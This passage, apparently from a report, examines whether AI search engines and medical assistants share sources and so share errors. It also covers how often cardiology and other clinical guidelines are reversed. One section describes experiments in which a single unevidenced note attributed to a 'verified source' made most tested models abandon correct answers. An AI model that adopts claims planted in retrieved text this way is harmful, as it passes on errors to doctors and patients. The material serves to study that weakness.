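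Ordinary search may be at least as concentrated. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran 55,936 queries, most of them based on trending topics in the United States, through six AI search engines and through Google and Bing. All six AI engines had a lower Gini index than the two traditional engines, meaning their sources were less concentrated. The difference was statistically significant against both Google and Bing only for Gemini and Grok, and against Google alone for ChatGPT. But Gemini cited no websites in 38% of its answers, and Grok cited none in 82%. Citing so little gives an engine fewer chances to repeat a domain, which by itself lowers its index.

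Zhang and colleagues also compared AI search with ordinary search answer by answer. On average, Perplexity cited 41% of the domains on Google's first page for the same query, ChatGPT and Google's own Gemini each cited 12%, and Grok cited 6%.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) report the highest overlap between AI engines in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They put 120 questions in Chinese and English to ten AI search platforms and compared the domains that each platform cited most often. Google's AI search and Grok shared eight of their top ten domains, a Jaccard overlap of 0.67. But across all pairs, the average overlap was 0.20 for the top 20 domains, or about seven shared domains, and 0.16 for the top 50. Some of the differences are related to who owns the cited sites. Baidu's assistant Wenxin gave 24% of its citations to sites that Baidu owns, almost 14 times the share those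 sites received on other platforms.

At the other extreme, *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) found almost no overlap in the sources that four engines cited. The engines answered 15 commercial questions on the same day and cited 528 different web addresses, of which 509 appeared in only one engine and none appeared in all four. For a given question, the average Jaccard overlap between two engines was 0.008 for addresses and 0.027 for domains. Each engine spread its citations fairly widely, with an effective number of domains between 43 and 61. All 15 questions were about software for improving a company's visibility in AI search, which Tannenbaum's company sells.

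| Audit | Questions | What it compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | 712 on politics, health and the environment | Citations per domain, four engines together | Gini index of 0.68 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 55,936, mostly on trending topics | Citations per domain, each engine separately | AI search slightly less concentrated than Google and Bing |
| Liu and colleagues | 120 on products, technology, news and opinion | Each platform's most cited domains | Top-ten overlap of 0.67 for the closest pair |
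| Tannenbaum | 15 on marketing software | Exact addresses, question by question | 509 of 528 addresses in one engine only |

### Why the results differ

The Gini figures measure how concentrated citations are and reveal little about whether platforms share sources, so they do not conflict with the overlap figures. The two overlap figures differ partly because Liu and colleagues added up citations across all 120 questions before comparing platforms. Reddit was the most cited domain on both Google's AI search and Grok, for example, but the two may have cited it for different questions. Tannenbaum compared the engines one question at a time, which is closer to what a doctor does when checking one assistant's answer against another's.

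Measured overlap also depends on whether a study counts domains or addresses. Two engines that cite different Wikipedia articles share a domain but not an address. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's data, the four engines' separate counts add up to 11,369 domains, of which 7,675 are distinct, so the average domain appeared in about one and a half engines. For addresses, the separate counts add up to 27,264, of which 26,266 are distinct. At most 998 addresses can therefore have appeared in more than one engine, so at least 96% appeared in only one. That is very close to Tannenbaum's result, from a much larger and more varied set of questions. Both figures are based on exact addresses, so they may miss some sharing. For example, if an engine adds a tracking tag to its links, a page that two engines cite counts as two.

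How concentrated citations appear depends on what counts as a domain. In *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (Żatuchin, 2026), 18% of domains account for 80% of 131,514 citations. The figure is 21% when subdomains are counted separately, so that the Finnish and Polish Wikipedias become two sources. Wikipedia, counted as one domain, was the most cited source in 11 of the 12 languages studied.

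An engine's citations also vary by chance. Tannenbaum compared the pages each engine cited for a question with those it cited for the same question a day later, and the average overlap was 0.33. Two doctors who ask the same assistant the same question may therefore see different sources.

AI systems that use different sources can still share errors. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC reports in six languages. The chatbots drew on noticeably different pools of sources, yet all six did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79% against 89–91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, they cited the English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages often lacked the details needed to answer the questions.

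### Audits of health questions

Nobody appears to have published an audit of how often several AI systems base the same clinical answer on the same synthesis. Allaham and Diakopoulos come closest, with 257 health questions by the count in their tables, but they give no Gini index or overlap for health alone. In their tables, the four engines' separate counts for health questions add up to 8,909 addresses, of which 8,640 are distinct. So, as a rough limit, at least 97% of the pages appeared in only one engine, with the same reservation about exact addresses.

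Other health audits cover a single engine or compare one with ordinary search, and they do not suggest that guidelines and official advice dominate what consumers see. The largest audit covers the AI Overviews that Google shows above its results for health searches in German. According to SE Ranking's *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites*, YouTube was the most cited domain, with 4.43% of 465,823 citations, followed by the public broadcaster NDR with 3.04%. TechSpot reported that the MSD Manuals, a medical reference work, came third with 2.08%. eWeek's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries* puts academic journals and government health institutions together at about 1%. Google replied that health authorities and licensed doctors also publish on YouTube.

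*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared AI Overviews with the top five ordinary Google results for medical questions. The Overviews cited 44% of those results and relied more on commercial health publishers, while the ordinary results included more academic health systems and government services.

The mix of sources also depends on the subject. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* examined 3,081 links in Copilot's answers about dietary supplements and classed 73% of them as unverified, mostly blogs and other unregulated medical sites. Answers to specialist questions use more academic sources. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Utility in Biologic Therapy for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, 29 of ChatGPT's 48 sources were academic. *AI dialogues in cartilage repair* found that ChatGPT, Google and DeepSeek all drew mainly on academic and government sources for questions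 about tissue engineering. In *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, four chatbots all named the World Health Organization as a credible source on vaccination, although naming a source does not show that a model has used it.

Curated clinical products probably share sources the most, but these audits leave them out. Some of them license the same journals. UpToDate Expert AI draws on a single reference work, so its effective number of domains is one by design.

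### Different pages that repeat one guideline

Suppose one assistant answers a question about daily aspirin from a hospital's patient page and a news story, and another uses a commercial health site and a cardiologist's video. They share no page or domain, so the Jaccard overlap of their sources is zero. If all four sources took their advice from the US Preventive Services Task Force, a mistake by that panel would still reach both assistants. An audit of citations would miss this shared dependence because it would count four separate sources.

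Readers often have no way to notice this. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) examined pages that ChatGPT cited for health questions and found that 61% listed no references and 65% named no author. About 41% were undated or from before 2020, so a reader could not easily tell whether they reflected current advice. AI may have written some of the pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran cited pages through an AI-text detector, which flagged 16% of those cited for health questions. If a model learned a guideline's advice in training and then wrote such a page, the page is not independent evidence for that advice.

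One experiment suggests that an AI engine's answer may change very little when the cited domains change. *Ask Again* (2026) repeatedly put the same questions to AI engines and scored the similarity of the ranked lists in their answers, with 1 meaning identical. Pairs of ChatGPT runs that used the same search query averaged 0.82 when they cited the same domains and 0.77 when they cited different ones. The different pages may have contained much the same information, or the model may have relied mainly on its training. In either case, a reader who saw different citations would have overestimated how independent the two answers were.

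Counts by domain can also overstate how much AI systems share sources. PubMed Central holds papers by many thousands of research teams. YouTube carries videos by both professors of medicine and supplement sellers, so two assistants that both cite it may be relying on unrelated sources.

A better audit would trace each recommendation in an answer to its source synthesis and calculate the overlap between syntheses. Even that would understate the dependence if the syntheses draw on the same trials.

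### Deference to a "verified source"

Sharing a source leads to shared errors only if the systems repeat what they find. They usually do when the source is good, and users want them to. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots almost always answered correctly once they had retrieved the right article, and that more than 70% of errors came from a failed search. Correlated failure depends on how a model behaves when the source is wrong but the model would have answered correctly without it.

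*Source deference* is a model's tendency to adopt a claim because someone attributes it to an authoritative source. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, measured it in eight models, five with downloadable weights and three available only through a company's service. They asked each model trivia questions in three versions, one with no source, one with a note endorsing the correct answer, and one with a note endorsing a wrong answer. The notes took the form "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]". The models answered in their own words because a multiple-choice format might have made the test recognizable to them.

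Kumar and Chopra then counted flips, which are questions that a model answered correctly without a note but, after seeing the misleading note, answered with the wrong answer it endorsed. This excludes questions that the model would have got wrong anyway, so ignorance isn't counted as deference.

| Model | Correct answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% |
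| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% |

Seven of the eight models dropped between 45% and 88% of their correct answers because of one sentence that offered no evidence. Gemini-3.1-Pro's answers hardly changed. Kumar and Chopra regard this as a real exception, since the same wording worked on all the other models. However, their software could read only 77% of Gemini's answers, against more than 90% for every other model. The result also doesn't show whether Gemini weighs sources well or largely ignores them, because both would look the same on questions that a model can already answer.

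Adding one resistant model makes it much less likely that all the models will be wrong together. If Grok-4.20, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro all read the same misleading note on a question that each would otherwise get right, and they flip independently at the measured rates, Grok and GPT-5.4 are both wrong 39% of the time. All three are wrong only 0.2% of the time, because Gemini rarely flips. When the note misleads any of the models, a doctor who investigates every disagreement would therefore nearly always have a reason to check, but one who follows the majority would still be misled in about 39% of cases.

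The effect depends on how authoritative the note sounds. Kumar and Chopra kept the question and the wrong answer fixed and varied only the wording, from a hedged suggestion to an attribution to a verified source. In all five open-weight models, the hedged version caused the fewest flips and the "verified" version the most, though the two wordings in between did not always follow the order of apparent authority. Since the wrong answer was always the same, the models must have responded to how authoritative the note sounded and not just to the mention of an answer.

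### A source's claim and a user's claim

Developers already train models against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. That training might also help models resist wrong sources. To test this, Kumar and Chopra replaced the source note with a claim by the user: "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is [X]".

The source note misled most models much more than the user's claim did. It raised Grok-4.20's rate of wrong answers by 80 percentage points, while the user's claim raised it by less than one. For GPT-5.4, the source note added 35 points and the user's claim slightly reduced errors. The difference was smaller for Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1, and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both.

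This comparison is not quite fair, because the source is "verified" while the user is only "pretty sure". A further test on three models kept the quoted claim the same and changed only whether the speaker was described as "a verified expert source" or "the user". The source still had the greater effect, by 20 points in Qwen3.5, 50 in GPT-OSS and 34 in OLMo-3.1. The comparison is still uneven, because only the source is called a verified expert.

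Kumar and Chopra also looked for the difference inside the open-weight models. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts with a wrong source note, subtracted the average for prompts without one, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave them a "source direction", *v*. They obtained a "user direction" in the same way from prompts with a user's wrong claim. Then, while the model was answering, they removed the part of each activation *h* that lay along the chosen direction:

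*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*.

If the model needs that part to register the source's endorsement, it should now be less inclined to follow the source.

| Model | Direction removed | Change in agreement with a wrong source | Change in agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
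| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In these three models, removing the source direction cut agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user direction cut it by at most 11 points. The effects on agreement with the user were less distinct. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced this agreement at least as much as removing the user direction did. The two directions are also nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction encodes that someone has endorsed an answer, and a small remainder encodes who, but their experiments do not prove this.

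The method did not work on every model. In OLMo-2, removing a direction linked to the model's general assistant persona had about the same effect as removing the source direction, so the result is weak evidence about sources. In Gemma-4, a closely related direction barely affected behaviour. The researchers could not examine the three closed models this way.

A model can pass a developer's sycophancy test and still accept whatever a retrieved page claims. A standard technique for reducing sycophancy lowered agreement with wrong sources by only 3 to 17 points in the same three models. Removing the source direction lowered agreement by only about 20 to 31 points when the misleading note appeared in a block formatted like a retrieved document, and that test did not involve a live search.

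### The rank of the person who endorses an answer

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, varied the authority more finely and included medical questions. They gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine, each followed by one line saying that a person thought the answer was, for example, B. For medicine, the person was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The line gave no reasons, so only the person's rank could make one endorsement more convincing than another.

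The models generally deferred more to higher-ranked endorsers, whether the endorsed answer was right or wrong. The clearest case was a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. Without an endorsement, it got 54% right. Its accuracy fell by 2 points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer and by 36 points when a board-certified physician did. The physician's wrong endorsements also made the model more confident. When the physician endorsed the correct answer, accuracy rose by 38 points, to about 92%.

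Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MedQA rose by 22 points from a baseline of 26% when the prompt included a first-year student's endorsement of a *wrong* answer. A wrong hint should not help, so adding any line at all probably changed how the model responded to the format. Mammen and colleagues read the answer from the probabilities a model assigned to the answer letters, without letting it write anything first. Their finding that reasoning models are just as susceptible is therefore weak evidence about models that work through a problem before they answer.

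In the same study, models changed their answers less readily on medical questions than on mathematical ones. That is mildly reassuring for clinical use, but the 36-point drop was on medical questions.

### When deference is the right policy

Following a source against its own answer can make a model more accurate. Suppose a source is wrong on 2.5% of yes-or-no questions, as in the five-system example, and a model is wrong on 7.9%, GPT-5.4's error rate on the trivia questions without an endorsement. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 10% of questions, and the source is right in 77% of those disagreements. By always deferring to the source, the model would cut its error rate from 7.9% to 2.5%. But all models that did this would be wrong on the same 2.5% of questions.

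Ignoring good sources can be far worse. When Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search, the chatbots' accuracy on the day's news fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. News is an extreme case because the models could not have learned the answers in training, but they also could not have learned a guideline published after their training ended.

A remedy for deference therefore has to preserve the benefit of correct sources. In a separate experiment, Kumar and Chopra removed a more general "authority direction" from four models, which cut agreement with wrong sources from 43% to 5% in Qwen3.5 and by 16 to 30 percentage points in the other three. General knowledge and arithmetic scores did not change detectably, though the tests were too small to rule out a loss of several points. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the altered models still accepted corrections from sources that were right.

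Trivia questions also differ from clinical ones. Most have a settled answer that appeared many times in the model's training data, which gives the model good reason to reject a bare note that contradicts it. A doctor's question may concern a rare disease or a close balance of benefit and harm, and the model may have no firm answer of its own. A real guideline also supports its claim to authority with arguments and references. Those could make an error more persuasive, or they could reveal it if the model compares the recommendation with the evidence for it. Flip rates from trivia therefore cannot be used to estimate how often assistants would repeat an error in a real guideline.

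A clinical version of the experiment would need real guideline passages, some intact and some with one recommendation altered, presented with and without the name of the issuing body. It would have to measure how often a model rejects the altered advice and how often it accepts the intact advice, because a model that often rejects both would be of little use with a sound guideline.

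## How often guidelines are reversed, and how models handle the change

The damage a shared guideline can do depends on how often guidelines are wrong. Nobody can measure that directly, because there is no list of correct answers to compare them with. Researchers instead count how often panels change their advice from one edition to the next, or how often trials contradict what doctors already do. Both counts combine changes that have different causes.

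### Why recommendations change

Some recommendations are wrong when the panel makes them. The panel may misread the evidence, apply it to patients nobody has studied, or rely on an untrustworthy trial, as happened with European advice on giving beta-blockers before surgery. Someone who checked the advice against the evidence available at the time could have caught such errors.

Other recommendations are reasonable until new evidence supersedes them. Checking them earlier would not have helped, and every AI system that uses the guideline will give the outdated advice until the panel revises the text and operators load the revision.

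Panels also drop or reword advice that nobody has shown to be wrong. They may merge two recommendations, move one to another guideline, or leave out a point that has become too obvious to state. In these cases, an AI system that repeats the old version may do no harm.

Guideline reversals can be hard to classify. National stroke guidelines used to recommend thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots, although trials in people who had just had a stroke were lacking. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2009 trial that tested the stockings in these patients. Clots formed in 10% of patients with stockings and 10.5% of those without, while adverse events occurred in 5% of patients with stockings and 1% of those without. The new evidence contradicted the recommendation, but the panels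 had also gone beyond the evidence they had when they made it.

### What happened to 619 strong recommendations

Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) followed 619 recommendations from one edition of a guideline to the next. The recommendations came from 11 American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines, on subjects including heart failure, atrial fibrillation and bypass surgery (Healio, *Durability of cardiology guideline recommendations varied over time*, 2014). All were Class I, the strongest grade, meaning doctors should give the treatment or perform the procedure. The earlier editions appeared between 1998 and 2007 and the later ones between 2006 and 2013. The median interval was six years (Nash, *A love-hate relationship with practice guidelines*, 2014).

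Four reviewers took each Class I recommendation from the earlier edition and looked for its counterpart in the later one. They counted it as downgraded if the new version was less definite, reversed if it contradicted the old one, and omitted if they found no counterpart. The panels kept 495 recommendations (80.0%). Of all the recommendations, 55 (8.9%) were downgraded, 2 (0.3%) were reversed and 67 (10.8%) were omitted, according to Medical Xpress' *Study examines variation in cardiology practice guidelines over time* (2014).

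In *Durability of cardiology practice guidelines varies with level of evidence*, Shah reports that cardiology recommendations with more evidence behind them lasted better. The guidelines stated a level of evidence for 448 of the recommendations.

| Evidence behind the recommendation | Kept in the next edition (95% confidence interval) | Odds ratio for downgrade, reversal or omission (95% confidence interval) |
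|---|---|---|
| Several randomised trials | 90.5% (83.2–95.3) | 1 (comparison group) |
| One randomised trial or observational data | 81.0% (74.8–86.3) | 3.49 (1.45–8.41) |
| Expert opinion | 73.7% (65.8–80.5) | 3.14 (1.69–5.85) |

The odds ratios account for differences between guidelines, so they can't be calculated from the percentages alone. They also make the difference in risk look larger than it is. Panels weakened or dropped 19.0% of the recommendations based on one trial or observational data, twice the 9.5% for those based on several trials. The confidence intervals for the two groups with weaker evidence overlap almost completely, so the odds ratios do not show which group's recommendations are more likely to be weakened or dropped.

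Even among recommendations based on several trials, panels omitted 5.7% and downgraded or reversed 3.8%, according to NEJM's *Poor Retention of Guideline Recommendations* (2014). Shah adds that downgrades were most common for advice based on one trial or observational data, and omissions for advice based on opinion. This may be because a panel can re-examine data and weaken a claim, while an opinion without data is easier to leave out.

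The share of recommendations that panels kept also ranged from 15.4% to 94.1% across guidelines. The lowest figure has a confidence interval of 1.9% to 45.4%, which matches 2 recommendations kept out of 13, so it may be too imprecise to be informative about that subject.

### What these counts reveal about error rates

The 0.3% almost certainly understates how often strong cardiology advice is wrong, because many downgrades also correct errors. A panel that once told doctors to give a drug and now only allows it has usually decided that its earlier advice was too strong. An AI system that repeats the old version will recommend the treatment too strongly to patients who might have good reason to refuse it. Omissions can hide errors too, because panels often do not explain them. Neuman and colleagues urged guideline organisations to publish their reasons for each downgrade, reversal and omission.

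Even the recommendations that panels kept may be wrong. If nobody runs a trial, a panel has little reason to change its mind, and a mistaken opinion can stay in a guideline for several editions.

The 20% that were not retained are just as poor a measure of error, because they include harmless omissions. The downgrades are also ambiguous. According to Penn Today, the news site of the lead researcher's university, supplementary analyses suggested that new studies seldom caused them. Many seem to have come from experts reinterpreting existing research. In those cases, the earlier panel may have been too confident or the later one too cautious, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of downgrades.

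Outright reversals may have a different cause. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* examined 129 guidelines that had at least two editions between 1990 and 2019. It counted a reversal only when a society advised against something it used to recommend and did not replace it with a new recommendation. It found 11 reversals, and the panels presented new evidence for ten of them, including randomised trials for seven.

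In the earlier five-system example, the shared source was assumed to be wrong on 2.5% of questions. The next panel judged between 0.3% and 9.2% of the cardiology recommendations to be too strong or wrong, depending on how many downgrades count as corrections. The 2.5% figure falls within that range, but the range leaves out errors that panels kept or dropped without comment.

The share of recommendations that are reversed can also differ from the share of questions affected. Doctors may ask about daily aspirin thousands of times for each question about a rare valve defect. One mistake in advice that doctors often ask about could therefore produce more wrong answers than ten mistakes elsewhere in the same guideline.

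### How much evidence cardiology advice has

Most recommendations in cardiology belong to the two more fragile groups. In *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association*, Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019) counted 6,329 recommendations in 51 then-current guidelines. Cardiologists call evidence Level A if it comes from several randomised trials or one large one, Level B if it comes from one randomised trial or observational studies, and Level C if it is expert opinion alone.

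| Guidelines | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| American (2,930 recommendations) | 8.5% | 50.0% | 41.5% |
| European (3,399 recommendations) | 14.2% | 31.0% | 54.8% |

The strongest recommendations, Class I, were only somewhat better supported, with Level A evidence behind 14.2% of them in the American guidelines and 21.5% in the European ones. Across all recommendations in the American guidelines, the share at Level A varied by subject, from 2.0% for valve and congenital disease to 14.5% for general cardiology.

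Fanaroff and colleagues also compared 16 American guidelines with their previous editions. The median share of Level A recommendations was 11.7% in the older editions and 9.0% in the newer ones. European guidelines showed a similar small decline, from 17.6% to 15.1%. New trials can lower this share by raising more questions than they answer, but the number of Level A recommendations did not rise much either.

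A more recent review found little improvement. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* (Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) covered 76 guidelines published between January 2013 and September 2024. Level A evidence supported 14.1% of the recommendations, and 46.0% relied on expert opinion alone. Panels put 5,338 recommendations in Class I, the strongest class, but only 1,535 recommendations of any class had Level A evidence. Even if all 1,535 were in Class I, about 71% of Class I recommendations would still lack such evidence.

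Gomes and colleagues also scored how rigorously panels had worked, using eight items from the standard AGREE II checklist. The average score was 29 out of 56, with 36 for American guidelines and 24 for European ones. One item, scored from 1 to 7, covers whether the panel describes a procedure for updating its guideline. American guidelines averaged 2.7 on this item, and the European ones all scored 1. An operator who relies on a guideline without such a procedure has no stated schedule for checking whether the advice still holds.

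Advice based on weak evidence can still be right. The American Heart Association notes that clinicians may agree very clearly that a test or treatment works even when there are no randomised trials of it. For example, nobody needs a trial that withholds defibrillation from people in cardiac arrest. But the Level C label applies both to advice like this and to a panel's best guess.

### Trials that contradict established practice

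Herrera-Perez and colleagues searched trials rather than guidelines for "medical reversals", established practices that a randomised trial has found to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. These differ from reversed recommendations because a practice can be common without any guideline supporting it, and a panel may take years to respond to a trial.

The researchers read 15 years of *JAMA* and *The Lancet* and seven years of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found 396 reversals, of which 20% concerned cardiovascular disease and 33% concerned medication. The rate depends heavily on what one divides by:

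| Denominator | Number | Share that were reversals |
|---|---|---|
| All original articles | 7,036 | 6% |
| All randomised trials of a medical practice | 3,017 | 13% |
| Trials of an established practice | 1,644 | 24% |

The last row leaves out 1,373 trials of new treatments, which could not have reversed an established practice. The 24% is still not the share of established medicine that fails to work, because investigators tend to test practices they already doubt and leading journals may prefer surprising results. A single trial can also mislead. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive on 28%, and the researchers found no review for the rest. They had already removed 19 candidate reversals that reviews refuted.

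The rates were lower in cancer medicine. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology* reports 64 reversals in ten years of leading cancer journals. These made up 4% of the 1,542 randomised trials and 13% of the 495 that tested an established practice. No meta-analysis had examined the practice in 41 of the 64 reversals, so an AI system limited to syntheses might miss a contradiction already in the trial literature.

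### How quickly advice goes out of date

When evidence is arriving fast, even well-supported advice may not last a year. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, studied 26 "living" guidelines from Britain's NICE, where they work. Staff monitor these guidelines continuously and revise one recommendation at a time. NICE changed or removed half of the 1,182 recommendations within 739 days. Advice on drugs had a median life of 335 days, compared with 775 days for other treatments. In an earlier analysis the paper cites, ordinary NICE guidelines had a median life of 60 months.

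McFarlane and colleagues found that treatment recommendations based on quantitative evidence lasted a median of 205 days, while those based on committee consensus lasted 354. This doesn't necessarily contradict the cardiology results, because Neuman and colleagues counted only advice that a panel had weakened, reversed or dropped, whereas McFarlane and colleagues counted every update, including edits to wording and links. In a pandemic, new trials also keep arriving on questions that earlier trials addressed, while there may be no new data to test a consensus on how to organise a ward.

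A recommendation may be replaced quickly because a panel is paying attention. NICE took 29 days on average to publish a change once it had decided to revise a recommendation. An old recommendation may look more stable only because nobody has examined it.

### Models that have both the old and the new text

Updating the documents solves the problem only if the model uses the new text properly. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues) tested this in October 2026 with ChronoEvo, a benchmark built from pairs of successive clinical guidelines in which the later document revised the earlier one. GPT-5 extracted 1,849 apparent changes in recommendations, then checked each against both documents in a separate step. This left 1,709 revisions from 308 pairs, including 541 new recommendations, 149 changes in strength or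 certainty, 75 removals and 73 replacements.

The benchmark has three conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model receives no guideline text and must rely on its training. In the prior-only condition, it receives the old recommendation, like an assistant whose operator has failed to update its documents. In the full-evidence condition, it receives the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline.

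For the full-evidence condition, a grading model judged whether each answer recognised the revision, was clinically correct, and fully incorporated the new advice. For example, an answer saying that the American panel now leaves the decision on aspirin to doctor and patient would recognise the revision, but it would not fully incorporate the new advice if it failed to mention that this applies only to people aged 40 to 59 at raised cardiovascular risk.

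All 14 models recognised far more revisions than they fully incorporated. These are some of the results:

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
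| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, failed to fully incorporate 22% of revisions even though it had the relevant evidence. Most of those answers were probably still acceptable, since only 8.4% of all its answers were clinically wrong. MedGemma still had the problem despite its medical training. Larger models usually gave better answers, but within a model family the gap between recognising and incorporating a revision did not shrink significantly with size.

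Two clinicians checked 300 answers without seeing the automatic grades. They judged that 92.3% recognised the revision and 52.0% fully incorporated it. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 were clinically incorrect, so the missing details often mattered. The clinicians were stricter than GPT-5, which had graded 57.3% of the same answers as complete, so harsh automatic grading probably did not produce the gap between recognising a revision and fully incorporating it. However, the sample deliberately overrepresented certain types of case, and both clinicians were surgical specialists.

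### Replaced recommendations and the effect of prompting

Zeng and colleagues examined the errors of one small model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. When the new guideline replaced one recommendation with another, the model recognised the replacement 94.5% of the time but fully incorporated it only 41.1% of the time. It fully incorporated removals 72.0% of the time. These figures are rough because they come from only 73 replacements and 75 removals. The differences across all 12 types of change were not statistically significant overall, and the only pairwise difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons was between replacements and removals.

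The model kept outdated content in 10.7% of its answers about changes in strength or certainty, compared with 3.0% for new recommendations. It also did this more often when a panel had widened or narrowed the group of patients a recommendation covered. These revisions can be easy to miss because much of the old wording still applies. For example, a panel may change "should" to "may" or add an age limit.

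The researchers then explicitly told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated evidence over the old recommendation. The share of answers containing outdated advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that fully incorporated the update rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Such a prompt could not have helped much more, because outdated advice was only a small part of the problem. Other common errors included missing qualifications, the wrong strength and the wrong group of patients.

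A curated collection would give the model the new text without the old recommendation if its operator deleted superseded editions, but none of the three conditions tests this. The benchmark also supplies the right documents, while a real assistant has to find them. Performance in a product could therefore be better or worse than these figures.

The success rates do not show whether different models fail on the same revisions. Some overlap is plausible, because Qwen3-4B did worse when the updated recommendation was long, and other models may also struggle with a long list of conditions. If so, several assistants could omit the same condition even when the guideline itself is correct.

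### Whether models can tell how strong the evidence is

An assistant could compensate for fragile advice by warning that the evidence is weak. In June 2026, Tayebi Arasteh tested whether 22 open-weight models could do this (*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*). He assembled 20,611 clinical claims whose evidence was graded high, moderate, low or very low, and asked each model to grade the claims in a held-out test set. The median accuracy was 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt did not help. The 22% median excludes six models that gave no usable grades without examples.

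He also trained a simple classifier to predict the grade from each model's activations, with a median accuracy of 47%. The models' internal states therefore contained information about the strength of evidence that was missing from their answers. This information was distinct from whether a claim was true, which matters because well-supported practices are sometimes overturned.

The gap is less impressive than it looks. The classifier learned from more than 14,000 graded claims, while the models saw eight at most. Much of the signal came from the wording of the claims, and a classifier trained on some topics or grading systems did not work on others. The smallest model had the clearest signal, which would be odd if the signal reflected medical understanding.

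The grades were also unusual. About 96% of the graded claims came from an automated database of trial reports, and a trial's grade depended on its risk of bias relative to other trials in the collection. A model that used "moderate" in its ordinary sense could easily disagree. But a different scale alone would not explain why the models' grades barely correlated with the true order.

The models graded isolated claims without documents, and none had more than 70 billion parameters, so the results do not apply directly to clinical products that grade retrieved studies. They do suggest that when a panel has already graded its evidence, the software should copy that grade from the guideline instead of asking the model to estimate it.

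### Which recommendations deserve the least confidence

An AI system should be most cautious about a strong recommendation that relies on expert opinion or a single study, especially if it concerns drugs in an active field of research and the panel has not reviewed it for years. The word "should" makes such advice sound settled. The software can identify these recommendations from the class, level of evidence and date in the guideline, so the model does not need to make a medical judgement.

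The assistant should also add a warning to advice that is missing from the latest edition. It should not present this advice as current, and it should not call it disproved unless the panel has given a reason.

When a panel has recently revised a guideline, the new text may be the best available, but a model's summary of it is less dependable, particularly if the panel changed the strength of the recommendation, the eligible patients or the treatment itself. The assistant should show the panel's exact wording next to its own summary, so that a doctor can see any age limit or exception the summary left out.

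## How one discredited trial reaches many answers

Readers cannot tell from a recommendation's class, level of evidence and date whether the trials behind it are trustworthy. European cardiologists' advice to start beta-blockers before surgery carried the highest grade and drew on randomised trials. Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure, and doctors hoped that a short course would prevent heart attacks during and after operations on parts of the body other than the heart. The main supporting trials turned out to be unreliable, but the advice kept its grade for more than two and a half years after this became public.

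### The trials and the guideline panel

Don Poldermans, a professor at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, led six studies known as DECREASE (Dutch Echocardiographic Cardiac Risk Evaluation Applying Stress Echocardiography). Two of them, DECREASE I and IV, were randomised trials of starting beta-blockers before surgery. In 1999, his team reported a 91% reduction in deaths and heart attacks in DECREASE I. Cole and Francis (2014) call this figure improbably large in *Perioperative β blockade*.

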